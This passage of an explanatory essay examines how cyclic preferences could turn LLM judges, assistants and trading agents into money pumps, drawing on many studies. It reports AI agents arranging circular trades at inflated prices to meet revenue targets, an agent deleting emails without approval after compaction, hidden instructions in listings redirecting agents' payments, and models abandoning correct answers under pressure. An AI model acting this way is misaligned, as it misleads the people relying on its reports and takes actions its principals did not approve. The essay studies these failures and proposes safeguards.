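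A system that already uses a knockout could add a final check that compares the winner with every draft it has not yet met. For ten drafts, this brings the total to at most 17 comparisons. The check would reveal that A beats A−, but the system would then need another rule to choose its output.

#### Beating every accepted draft

In a refinement loop, the system can require each revision to beat every draft it has accepted so far. Starting from A, it accepts C. It then rejects B, which beats C but loses to A, and A−, which loses to both A and C, so it returns C. The same rule stopped the standard pump by forbidding trades for anything worse than an option one has passed up.

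The rule must compare each revision only with drafts that the system has accepted. Suppose revisions also had to beat rejected drafts, and the drafts arrived in the order B, A−, C, A. The system would accept A− because it beats B, and reject C because it loses to B. It would then reject A because it loses to C, and return A−. If only accepted drafts count, A only has to beat B and A−, so the system accepts it.

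As with trades, the starting point determines the result. With A, B and C, the system always ends with the draft that beats the one it started with, whichever of the other two comes next. Someone who chooses the first draft can therefore steer the output.

The rule also makes a noisy judge more conservative. If the judge errs independently in one comparison in ten, a revision that is better than all five accepted drafts will pass only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

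A developer who wants a safeguard that uses less computation can compare the final draft with the first and return whichever the judge prefers. This takes one extra comparison and prevents the system from returning a worse version of the first draft, but the system could still return a worse version of a later draft.

#### Scoring on one scale

If a judge scores each draft once and the system reuses those scores in every round, the comparisons cannot form a cycle, and the system needs only one judgement per draft. The order of comparison can then affect the result only if scores are tied.

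The disadvantage of scoring answers is that the scores often disagree with direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues asked judges to score answers from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs. For four judges, between 23% and 37% of pairs conflicted, including pairs where the judge gave equal scores but preferred one answer. Using a 100-point scale and averaging over the scores the judge might give reduced the conflicts to between 15% and 29%.

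Wang and colleagues also improved the comparisons by adding up the probabilities the judge gave to a win, a loss and a tie across both orders, instead of recording only its verdict in each. This reduced the share of five-answer sets with a violation from 24% to 6% for GPT-4o, and from 15% to 4% for Llama 3.1 70B. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

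#### Randomising

Shuffling the list before a knockout prevents anyone from steering the result by choosing the order. It does not prevent the loss, since two of the 24 orders of the four-reply menu still return A−. A supplier can still improve its chances by adding more candidates. Random choice works better after the system has compared all pairs and removed options such as A−, but those comparisons require extra compute.

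### Training on pairwise preferences

Developers face the same problem when they train a model on human comparisons of pairs of responses. As explained earlier, reward models cannot represent a cycle in those comparisons. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* also proves that if the majority preferences contain no cycle, some reward model can represent them.

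It then addresses the probability of a cycle when at least three people rank the responses. Under a standard model in which their rankings vary randomly, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows, and the probability that one response beats all the others approaches zero. Real annotators may agree more than this model assumes, especially on questions with a correct answer.

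A reward model misrepresents a cycle, but it is a safe judge for a knockout because the response with the highest score wins whatever the order of comparisons. A model that represents the cycle accurately can lead the system from A to C, then to B, and then to A−, just as the original preferences would. A developer therefore has to choose between a judge that reproduces people's preferences and one that produces a stable choice.

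Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, represent preferences with a score plus a separate cyclic part. In the simplest version, the cyclic part places each response on a circle. The strength of the preference for response i over response j is then

r(i) − r(j) + sin(angle from i to j),

where r is the score. A positive result means that the model prefers i. Suppose A, B and C have equal scores and sit 120 degrees apart. A then beats B by about 0.87, B beats C by 0.87, and C beats A by 0.87. If A− sits at the same point as A but has a score 0.1 lower, it loses to A by 0.1 and still beats B by 0.77. The model can therefore represent every preference that the knockout example needs.

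This method calculates a score and a position once for each response, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of responses. A model that reads every pair together needs much more computation as the list grows. Huang and colleagues report that adding the cyclic part improved accuracy on a standard test of reward models, by 1.23% for one small model. The method did especially well on questions with several equally good answers, so the improvement is not clear evidence that human preferences often form cycles.

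Nash learning from human feedback, discussed earlier, uses pairwise preferences instead of scores. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that the ideal result of this training is a mixture of several responses exactly when no single response beats all the others. If there are no ties between responses, the mixture contains at least three. When the result is a mixture, the trained model itself chooses among the responses at random, so the system doesn't need a knockout to select one.

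Training can also cycle, because it can act as a refinement loop on the model itself. If developers kept replacing a model with any new version that beat it, a later version could lose to one they had already discarded. Xu and colleagues point to a precedent in systems that play StarCraft and Dota 2, where strategies can beat one another in a circle. The developers of those systems trained them against a varied population of opponents and tested them in tournaments, because beating one opponent did not reliably show progress.

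## Conversations of many turns

A conversation is a series of queries. The user chooses each question, often after acting on the previous answer, and a shop or website can influence the order of the questions through the options it shows. A language model normally receives the whole conversation with every new message, so its earlier answers are in its context.

### A booking that returns to where it started

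Suppose a traveller has booked flight A and asks an assistant before making any change. The assistant compares flights by arrival time, legroom and luggage allowance, which rank the flights in the same pattern as accuracy, brevity and tone ranked the replies. So it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by enough to outweigh the airline's $20 change fee.

The traveller first asks about flight C, and the assistant recommends it. The next day they ask about B, and the assistant recommends changing again. They then ask whether A was better, and the assistant says it is better than B. The traveller makes all three changes, has flight A again and has paid $60.

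The flight booking serves as the holding, the traveller's questions set the order in which flights are compared, and the traveller can pay the fees. The assistant's preferences stay the same throughout. Separability, the last of the five conditions, holds if the assistant compares only the current flight with the proposed one. The traveller, as the assistant's principal, bears the whole loss, and the airline collects the fees. If the airline also runs the assistant, it is a principal too, and it profits from the traveller's loss.

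As with the warehouse, this loss is exploitation in the strict sense only if the assistant knew at the start which changes the traveller would ask about. A traveller who simply keeps asking for something better will cycle through the same three recommendations, because the assistant can always find a flight that beats the current one.

The traveller loses out only if they act between questions. If they ask all three questions before changing anything, the answers contradict one another but the traveller loses nothing. Returning to A is also reasonable if something has changed, for example if the traveller's meeting has moved and arrival time now matters most. Similarly, Andrews suggests keeping a model's role fixed when testing its consistency, because it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

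### What the transcript can prevent

An assistant can avoid some of these fees by using the transcript, but how much it saves depends on the rule it follows.

| Assistant | C for A | B for C | A again | Final flight | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the last message | Accept | Accept | Accept | A | $60 |
| Sees the transcript but judges each offer alone | Accept | Accept | Accept | A | $60 |
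| Refuses to return to an earlier flight | Accept | Accept | Refuse | B | $40 |
| Refuses anything worse than a flight already passed up | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | C | $20 |

The first assistant can advise the traveller only if the message says which flight they hold. The second has the full record but judges each offer separately, so the record makes no difference. Its last recommendation is defensible, because by then the traveller cannot recover the $40 already spent, and the assistant values A over B by more than the additional $20 the switch costs.

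The third assistant notices the circle in time to save the last $20, but it leaves the traveller with B, which it ranks below A, the flight they started with. The fourth follows the rule about passed-up options, so it refuses B because it ranks B below A. The traveller ends with C, which the assistant prefers to A even after the fee.

The transcript contains everything needed to apply this rule, because the rule depends on earlier turns and not on what the traveller will ask next. But the rule has to reset when the traveller's needs change, or it could exclude a flight that now suits them better.

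An assistant could also make each new answer fit its earlier ones, as Goldstein suggests. After recommending C over A and B over C, it would have to rank B over A. It would therefore behave like the third assistant and leave the traveller with B.

Goldstein notes that one model could act as many different agents in this way, depending on how it answers the first questions. The order of the questions can therefore decide the ranking:

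- If the first two questions compare A with B and B with C, the ranking is A, B, C.
- If they compare B with C and C with A, it is B, C, A.
- If they compare C with A and A with B, it is C, A, B.

The model goes against its pairwise preference only on the third question. Whoever chooses which pair comes last can make any of the three flights rank first, so the model can still be open to steering even when the conversation removes the cycle.

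A transcript also makes the next trade easier to propose. It shows that the traveller now holds C, so a short message asking about B is enough to get a recommendation. Without it, the assistant would first have to ask what the traveller had booked. Similarly, a seller who can see the latest change knows which flight to advertise next.

A model may not use a record even when it is in context. The 2025 paper *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* describes a failure it calls "preference slot oblivion", in which language models lose track of a user's earlier preferences as a dialogue gets longer. An assistant that lost track of the traveller's need for legroom could change its ranking without being given a reason.

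### Do models keep to their earlier answers?

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how seeing its earlier answer affects a model's final answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, then asked it for a final answer to each. In half of the conditions the second prompt showed the model's first answer, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx".

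The second prompt also described advice from another language model. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could choose whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All types together | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |

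When the model's first answer was visible and the adviser gave none, the model never changed it. Showing the model its answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible.

In a further test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was not simply copying what it had apparently said before. It still kept the false answer in about a quarter of cases, which shows that a false record can mislead a model even on a question it can otherwise answer perfectly.

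These questions have correct answers, and the model faced the same question twice, whereas no question repeats in the booking example. The assistant can keep its view that C is better than A and still recommend B over C, so sticking to earlier answers does not by itself prevent a cycle. The assistant would also have to work out what its answers imply together.

The pump could still stop if recommending an option makes the model rate that option more highly. After recommending C, the model may then advise against switching from C to B. Its preferences would have changed during the conversation, and the pump works only if they stay fixed.

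Psychologists have long studied a similar effect in people, who tend to adjust their attitudes to fit what they have freely done. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) tested GPT-4o for it in 900 runs. The researchers asked for an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay. In some runs they told GPT-4o that it could choose the side but that they had more need of essays on one side, and in others they assigned the side. Like people, GPT-4o adjusted its attitudes to fit what it had written, and the effect depended on whether it appeared to have a choice. Because the experiment measured attitudes to a politician, it supports but does not establish the idea that choosing a flight could raise a model's rating of it.

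Evidence about possessions suggests the opposite. People usually ask more to give up an item than they would pay to get it. This endowment effect makes them slow to trade, which gives them some protection from money pumps. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak et al., 2026) asked language models for buying and selling prices for ordinary goods such as a ceramic mug. With neutral wording, every model tested priced an item lower when it had just received it than when it did not own it.

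If the same pattern applied to bookings, a model could keep advising swaps between only two flights. Suppose it values either flight at $80 when the traveller holds it and at $100 when they don't. It would advise paying up to $20 to swap A for B, and then up to $20 to swap back. The value of each flight depends on whether the traveller holds it, so this is not a cyclic preference among fixed options. However, Tak and colleagues collected prices and did not offer swaps. The models they tested included several small ones, such as Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B, so larger assistants may behave differently.

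The rest of the conversation can also affect an answer. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looked at questions that came up more than once in a set of 100 conversations with Llama 3.1. Some of these questions got different kinds of answers in different conversations, and this happened more often when a conversation stayed on one topic. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reviews work in which persuasion over several turns changed models' stances. A developer who tests with separate prompts might therefore find a cycle that disappears in a conversation, or miss one that a conversation would produce.

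### Reversals under challenge

Users often question an answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested four small models by telling them that their answer to a multiple-choice question did not seem right and asking if they were sure. The researchers limited the length of the reply and then read off the model's final answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B gave up 38.7% of its right answers when the limit cut its reply short, compared with 12.4% when it finished. Replies may be longer on harder questions, so the cut-off may not have caused the whole difference. A developer who limits reply length to save money should still check how the model responds when users question its answers.

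Such a challenge contains no argument, so a model that changes its answer may be responding only to the user's disapproval. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of arguments separately. They had each of seven models write an argument for a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question. In a new session, they asked the question normally. If the model answered correctly, they showed it the argument, without any sign that a user disagreed, and asked again.

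When challenged with an argument, Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4%, Llama 3.3 70B 75.8% and Llama 3.1 8B 97.3%. All seven models tested had reasoning switched off, so these rates may not apply to models that reason before they answer. The length of the argument made little difference on average. When the arguments came from other models, the identity of the challenged model explained 76.7% of the variation, while the identity of the model that wrote the argument explained only 12.0%.

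Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate for every model, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. That claim was true in the experiment, but a user or seller could make it falsely. For example, someone who wants the traveller to give up flight C could tell the assistant that it had argued for B the day before.

Repeated disagreement can make a model change sides several times. In the debate scenario of *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), Qwen 2.5 72B held its position for 4.90 turns on average and changed sides only 0.02 times per conversation. The 7B version held its position for 0.83 turns and changed sides 2.63 times. If each of those changes had led to a $20 rebooking, a conversation would have cost the traveller about $53. Reasoning models did better than the others in all scenarios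 tested.

A user's wishes can still sway a model that has given good advice throughout a conversation. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested models that advise caregivers, comparing conversations where the caregiver was neutral with ones where the caregiver preferred an inferior action. Within each condition, the researchers gave every model the same earlier turns, and they selected only turns where all the previous advice had been appropriate. The caregiver's preference still raised agreement with the inferior action by 10.1 to 33.4 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of case.

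A travel assistant has more reason than a medical one to defer to the user's preference. A traveller who says they would rather have flight B has given relevant information, since the trip is theirs, but a caregiver's preference does not make a worse treatment better for the patient. Changing the answer to suit the user can therefore be good service in travel and a failure in medicine.

### Telling pressure from a cycle

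None of these reversals shows that a model has cyclic preferences. A model that picks A over B and then, after a complaint, picks B over A has reversed its answer about one pair. A cycle requires three separate answers, all given without pressure.

There are six possible swaps among three flights. A developer could test each in two new conversations, one that describes the swap neutrally and one in which the user insists on it, and see which swaps the assistant accepts. For simplicity, we can ignore fees and random variation.

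| Assistant | Neutral question | Insistent user |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic, firm | A to C, C to B, B to A | The same three |
| Orderly (C, then B, then A), firm | A to C, A to B, B to C | The same three |
| Orderly (C, then B, then A), gives in | A to C, A to B, B to C | All six |

The two firm assistants each accept three swaps, but only the cyclic assistant's swaps lead back to the start. A user can lead the third assistant around the circle in either direction, even though its ranking contains no cycle.

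The remedies differ too, because the rule about passed-up options stops a cyclic assistant after one change, but an assistant that gives in to pressure may also drop the rule when the user objects to it. The developer then has to make the assistant firmer or put the limit outside the model, for example by having the booking system block a return to a cancelled flight unless the traveller confirms the total fees.

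### No direct test of successive trades

No published experiment seems to have offered a language model a series of trades around a cycle within one conversation. In the closest experiment, from *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), researchers gave a chatbot one of two food items and asked whether it wanted to exchange it for the other, but made no second offer. Andrews and Sarkar calculated the guaranteed profits they reported without placing bets with a model. A model that could see its earlier trades might refuse to complete a money pump based on answers it gave to separate queries.

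Researchers could run a direct test with existing methods. They would first need to find triples that a model ranks in a cycle when it sees each pair in a separate prompt. This may take a long search, since such triples are rare in large models. They would then give the model one of the three options and offer the others in turn for a small fee, stating each time which option the model currently holds.

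Half of the conversations could show the model its earlier decisions and half could hide them, as in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. If the model completed the circle less often when it could see its decisions, then seeing them would be helping it avoid exploitation. Stopping at the second offer would suggest that the model was taking into account the option it had passed up, or that it had become attached to its first choice. Stopping only at the third would suggest that it had recognised the circle after paying for most of it.

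## Agents that act, spend and trade over many steps

A travel assistant that only gives advice leaves the traveller to make each change. An agent makes the changes itself. Developers build one by running a language model in a loop:

1. A program gives the model an observation, such as the current stock, the bank balance and any new messages.
2. The model chooses an action that the program allows, such as placing an order or paying an invoice.
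3. The program carries out the action, which changes something outside the model.
4. The program reports the result as the next observation, and the loop starts again.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for testing agents, allows five actions: searching for businesses, sending text messages, proposing orders, paying, and receiving messages. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents ran the farms, roasters and shops of a simulated coffee trade for 90 days. If an agent has finished for the day, an offer from another firm restarts its loop. Other firms therefore influence both when an agent chooses and what its options are.

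An agent that trades over many steps can meet all five conditions of the money pump. Each action changes what the agent holds at the start of the next step. Counterparties set the order of the offers, and the agent pays the fees from its budget. The model's weights don't change between steps, so its preferences can stay fixed. Separability holds if the agent compares each offer only with what it has now.

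### A purchasing agent with $1,000

Suppose a firm gives an agent $1,000 to manage its packaging contract. Suppliers A, B and C charge the same price, and the agent compares them on delivery time, quality and payment terms. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The purchasing platform charges $5 for each change of supplier, and the agent is always willing to pay that fee to switch to a supplier it prefers.

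The firm starts with A. The agent switches to C, then to B, and then back to A, paying $5 each time, so one cycle costs $15. After 66 cycles it has spent $990. The last $10 pays for two more switches, for a total of 200, leaving the firm with B, which the agent ranks below A. In the coffee simulation, an agent can issue up to 20 commands a day. If the purchasing agent used all 20 to make one switch each, it would spend the whole budget in ten days.

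As with the random offers to the warehouse, nobody has to plan this. The two suppliers without the contract each have a reason to bid for it, and the agent always prefers one of them to its current supplier, so ordinary competition is enough to keep the agent moving around the cycle.

A broker who wanted to profit from the cycle would first have to discover it, but could learn all three preferences from the agent's answers to three offers. While the firm is with A, the broker offers B, and the agent refuses. The broker then offers C, and the agent accepts. The broker offers B again, and the agent accepts.

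Here too, the loss counts as exploitation in the strict sense only if the agent knew in advance which offers would come. Even with that knowledge, the agent might still lose, because suppliers who keep bidding act like the trader who repeats refused offers.

The firm could add several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Switches | Fees | Final supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $1,000 | B |
| Cap of $50 on total fees | 10 | $50 | C |
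| Log of past contracts, and a rule against anything worse than one already given up | 1 | $5 | C |
| Plan fixed at the start to keep A | 0 | $0 | A |
| Manager approves each switch, judging as the agent does | 200 | $1,000 | B |
| Manager approves each switch, using an orderly ranking | 0 to 2 | $0 to $10 | Depends on the ranking |

#### Spending cap

A cap limits the loss but does not stop the agent from cycling through suppliers. It can also leave the firm with a supplier that the agent ranks below the original one. With a cap of $10, the firm would pay for two switches and end up with B. A limit on the size of each payment would not help, because every fee is $5. If the $50 cap were monthly, the agent could still spend $600 a year.

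#### Log of past contracts

Like the transcript of a conversation, a log helps only if the agent applies a suitable rule to it. A rule against returning to a former supplier fails if that supplier comes back under another name. This risk is realistic, because *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studied fraud in which a single agent posts varied but equally fraudulent listings under several identities. The rule in the table compares terms, so a new name makes no difference. The log should therefore record each supplier's terms, and the agent should ignore terms that are no longer available. Otherwise it might reject B for being worse than an offer that A has since withdrawn.

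#### Plan fixed at the start

An agent that plans ahead chooses once among the possible results. Keeping A for free is better than ending with A after paying $15, so a suitable choice rule rules out trading around the full cycle. The firm could enforce the plan from outside by having the platform lock the contract for a year.

The drawback is that the agent can't respond to what it learns later. In the coffee simulation, one farm delivers reliably, and the other is cheaper to run but often ships late or short. Nobody tells the agents this, so a plan fixed on the first day wouldn't account for it.

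#### Approval by the principal

A manager who sees one request at a time and favours whichever supplier is better on two of the three criteria will approve every switch in the circle. Each request could list the past year's contracts and the total fees so that the manager can see the circle. A manager who ranks the suppliers in a consistent order will refuse at least one of the switches, and will approve a fee only to move to a supplier they prefer.

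Approval also takes attention. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people struggle to detect errors reliably when they must check long records of reasoning and keep switching between tasks. Ten minutes of a manager's time may cost more than the $5 fee.

The firm could use a second model as the approver, but that model may be too lenient. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop for the company's staff and gave discounts too freely. Anthropic then added an AI chief executive and required its approval for all financial decisions. According to Anthropic, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

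### Where an agent's memory fails

The log protects the purchasing agent only while the agent has access to it and retains the rule, and long-running agents can lose both.

#### Summarised context

A language model can read only a limited amount of text, and a long task eventually fills its context. The usual solution is compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and the summary replaces the full history. The purchasing agent's summary might include its current supplier (C), the $5 charge for switching, and B's offer. The agent can continue its task with this information, but because the summary omits A, the agent can't tell that B is worse than a supplier it has already given up.

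Instructions about what not to do are especially easy to lose when an agent's context is summarized. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a missing rule rarely came back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules, although the prompt asked both to keep any constraints.

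Salle and colleagues found that summaries in real coding sessions lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that an agent can recover the first kind from its own files, but the second kind often exists only in the conversation. A firm's purchase records would also survive compaction, but an agent that had lost the rule about past suppliers would have no particular reason to open them.

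In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

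Across their main tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions, compared with 81% of user constraints in the coding sessions. The tests were harder in some ways, because they mostly used smaller open models and stated the instruction once, at the start of a very long history. When Wang and colleagues stored the instructions separately and added them back after each summary, more than 90% survived. The purchasing firm could go further and put its rule in the program that signs contracts, so that enforcing it would not depend on the agent's memory.

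#### Restarts and notes

An agent that restarts with an empty context can use only its notes and files. Anthropic gave its shop agent tools for keeping notes on things like current balances and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history would not fit in the context.

In the coffee simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 kept a memo of payments due, cash forecasts and the next day's tasks. Such notes help an agent pay its bills on time. But if the purchasing agent kept only such notes, it would not know after a restart which suppliers it had given up.

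GPT-6 Astra wrote a trading script that, among other things, accepted any offer above a minimum price. A script that compares offers on price alone cannot have cyclic preferences, so it doesn't need a record of past trades to avoid trading in a circle. A script that picked whichever supplier was better on two of three criteria would repeat any cycle in those preferences exactly.

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in charge of a simulated town. Deleting the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any measured outcome, while replacing the underlying model changed all of them. But the agents hardly spent money. When 20 of them received a cash transfer, they still held almost 97% of it 311 simulation steps later. Because the agents seldom traded, there were few bad trades for memory to prevent.

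#### Work split among sub-agents

A lead agent may pass each decision to a sub-agent with its own context. Suppose three sub-agents each handle one of the purchasing agent's offers, and each reports switching to a better supplier. The lead agent can tell that the switches form a cycle only if the reports include both the old supplier and the new one.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, tested a similar problem with facts. They planted contradictory figures in collections of legal documents and asked agents to report anything suspicious. When a lead agent had to delegate the reading, its sub-agents found both figures 68.7% of the time, compared with 50.2% for an agent working alone. But the final report pointed out the contradiction in only 13.2% of cases with delegation, compared with 16.2% without it. Sub-agents reported both figures for only 35.2% of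 the pairs they had found.

Delegation did better than a single agent when one sub-agent had read both figures (34.2% against 22.5% for the same cases), but worse when different sub-agents had read them (10.0% against 18.9%). A circle of contracts also can't be seen from any single decision, so the firm should probably send every offer for the same contract to the same sub-agent.

Splitting up work still has advantages. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models it as a trade-off in which shorter contexts reduce errors but each handoff loses information. Decisions about one packaging contract involve little text, so the firm would gain little by splitting them up.

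### Losses in simulated markets and shops

Agents have lost money in many experiments, but the causes reported so far are not preference cycles. In most of these experimental markets, agents had little opportunity to trade around a cycle, because they bought goods to use or resell and did not keep swapping one holding for another.

#### The order of offers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, agents ordered meals or hired contractors for simulated customers. Every model tested chose the first proposal it received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. The paper suggests that the agents accepted the first satisfactory offer without comparing it with others. A business could therefore steer their choices by replying quickly.

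Seeing more businesses also led to worse purchases. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit after paying fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents were told to meet every requirement at the lowest price, which gives a ranking without cycles, and the losses came from failing to follow it. A cyclic ranking could also make choices depend on which options are shown. These two models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

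Opening offers can also influence the terms of a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over supply contracts. When buyers made the first offer, the correlation between opening and final quantities was 0.911, compared with 0.164 when sellers did. But the correlation was only 0.31 to 0.35 within each of the study's two buyer types, so much of the higher figure seems to reflect differences between the types. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) likewise found that the first offer in a simulated market anchored later ones. Anchoring affects how much an agent pays whether or not its preferences are cyclic.

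#### Persuasion

Some businesses in *Magentic Marketplace* advertised false awards or hid instructions to the agent in their descriptions. The hidden instructions often redirected all payments from GPT-4o and two smaller models to the dishonest business, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent without cyclic preferences would have been just as vulnerable to this manipulation.

Persuasion can nevertheless produce a loss that looks like a money pump. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the price difference needed to cancel the effect of a cue that a seller controls. Suppose a "recommended" badge is worth $8 to an agent, and two sellers of the same product take turns displaying it. The agent would pay a $5 fee to switch each time the badge moved. A money pump requires fixed preferences, but here the badge changes them. The firm could stop this loss by hiding badges from the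 agent, but that would not prevent losses from cyclic preferences.

#### Bargaining and competition

In the main coffee experiment, each of eight models ran the same roasting firm in turn. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned about $15,900 on average, while Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about $200. Sonnet paid around $4 a kilogram for unroasted coffee, and the other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe this advantage as largely a transfer from the farms. Better bargainers also gained at the other side's expense in Anthropic's staff marketplace.

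*Agent Bazaar* found that competing sellers cut their prices until they were selling below cost. Like the trades in a money pump, each cut may look sensible at the time, since it wins a sale from a rival. But the sellers lose money because they respond to one another's cuts, and this can happen even if no seller has cyclic preferences.

#### Circular trades

The coffee experiments did produce circular trades, though for a different reason. In a separate test, Sugiura and colleagues told the agents running both roasters that they had to reach $20,000 in revenue within 30 days or be replaced. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two firms buy the same amount of coffee from each other at an inflated price. When another copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, each firm sold the other 30 kilograms at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and recorded $30,000 in revenue.

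Trades at inflated prices happened in all three runs when the rival was GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro, in two of three when it was Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in none when it was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which refused.

These trades were not money pumps. The agents agreed on both sales together, and the two payments cancelled out, so neither firm collected a fee from the other. Each agent also got the higher revenue that its instructions rewarded. The trades misled the people who relied on the revenue figures.

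The agents' behaviour also depended on the target, and no model tested traded with the rival roaster without one. Adding one sentence to the prompt, either warning of an audit or prohibiting fraud, stopped the inflated trades, although the goods and the models were the same. The purchasing agent is not trying to deceive anyone, so a warning about fraud would give it no reason to stop switching suppliers.

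Such a scheme can still make a firm lose real business. When given a profit target, the two agents sold each other a kilogram of coffee for $12,000. One then turned down genuine orders because filling them would have used up the expensive coffee and turned its recorded profit into a loss. A firm that monitors its agents for goods that return to their starting point would notice both this scheme and a money pump. To tell them apart, it would have to check the agents' messages to each other and who ended up with the money.

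### Would a cycle in answers become a cycle in trades?

An agent whose answers to separate questions form a cycle might still behave differently when it has goods and money to manage.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's stated preferences affect how well it works. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The functions predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

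The researchers then gave each model writing tasks, including essays, grant abstracts and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Judges who didn't know which outcome each text was written for preferred the text for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance.

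When told directly that the competition mattered and that they needed to do well, the models produced the preferred text 76.8% of the time. So they could write better, but the preferred outcomes did not lead them to do so.

A cycle could still persist in trading despite this gap, because a money pump only requires an agent to accept the options it prefers when someone offers them, not to work harder for them. Accepting a swap is much closer to answering a question about two options than to writing a better essay. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

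The study does not show that a cycle would carry over either, because the models' answers passed its checks for transitivity. Those checks were needed because the accuracy figure alone does not rule out cycles. Any single ranking gets at least one of the three choices in a cyclic triple wrong, so an error rate of 5.6% is compatible with cycles in up to about 17% of triples (3 × 5.6%).

A trading agent's situation also differs from a preference test in ways that could remove a cycle or create one. The agent sees its balance, its instructions and often a long history. It may reason before it acts, or write a script that compares offers on price alone. Any of these might remove a cycle found in the test. But an agent that gave consistent answers in the test might trade in a cycle if sellers changed what it saw or if a summary dropped part of its instructions.

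A firm could try to train the cycle out of the model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which names the money pump as a risk to principals, reports that further training gave an open model a chosen attitude to risk with high precision. The researchers trained the model to follow a utility function over return and risk, and choices that follow such a function exactly can't form a cycle. They tested it on menus of investments, so a firm would still need to check how the model behaves when it holds a contract, pays fees and receives one offer after another.
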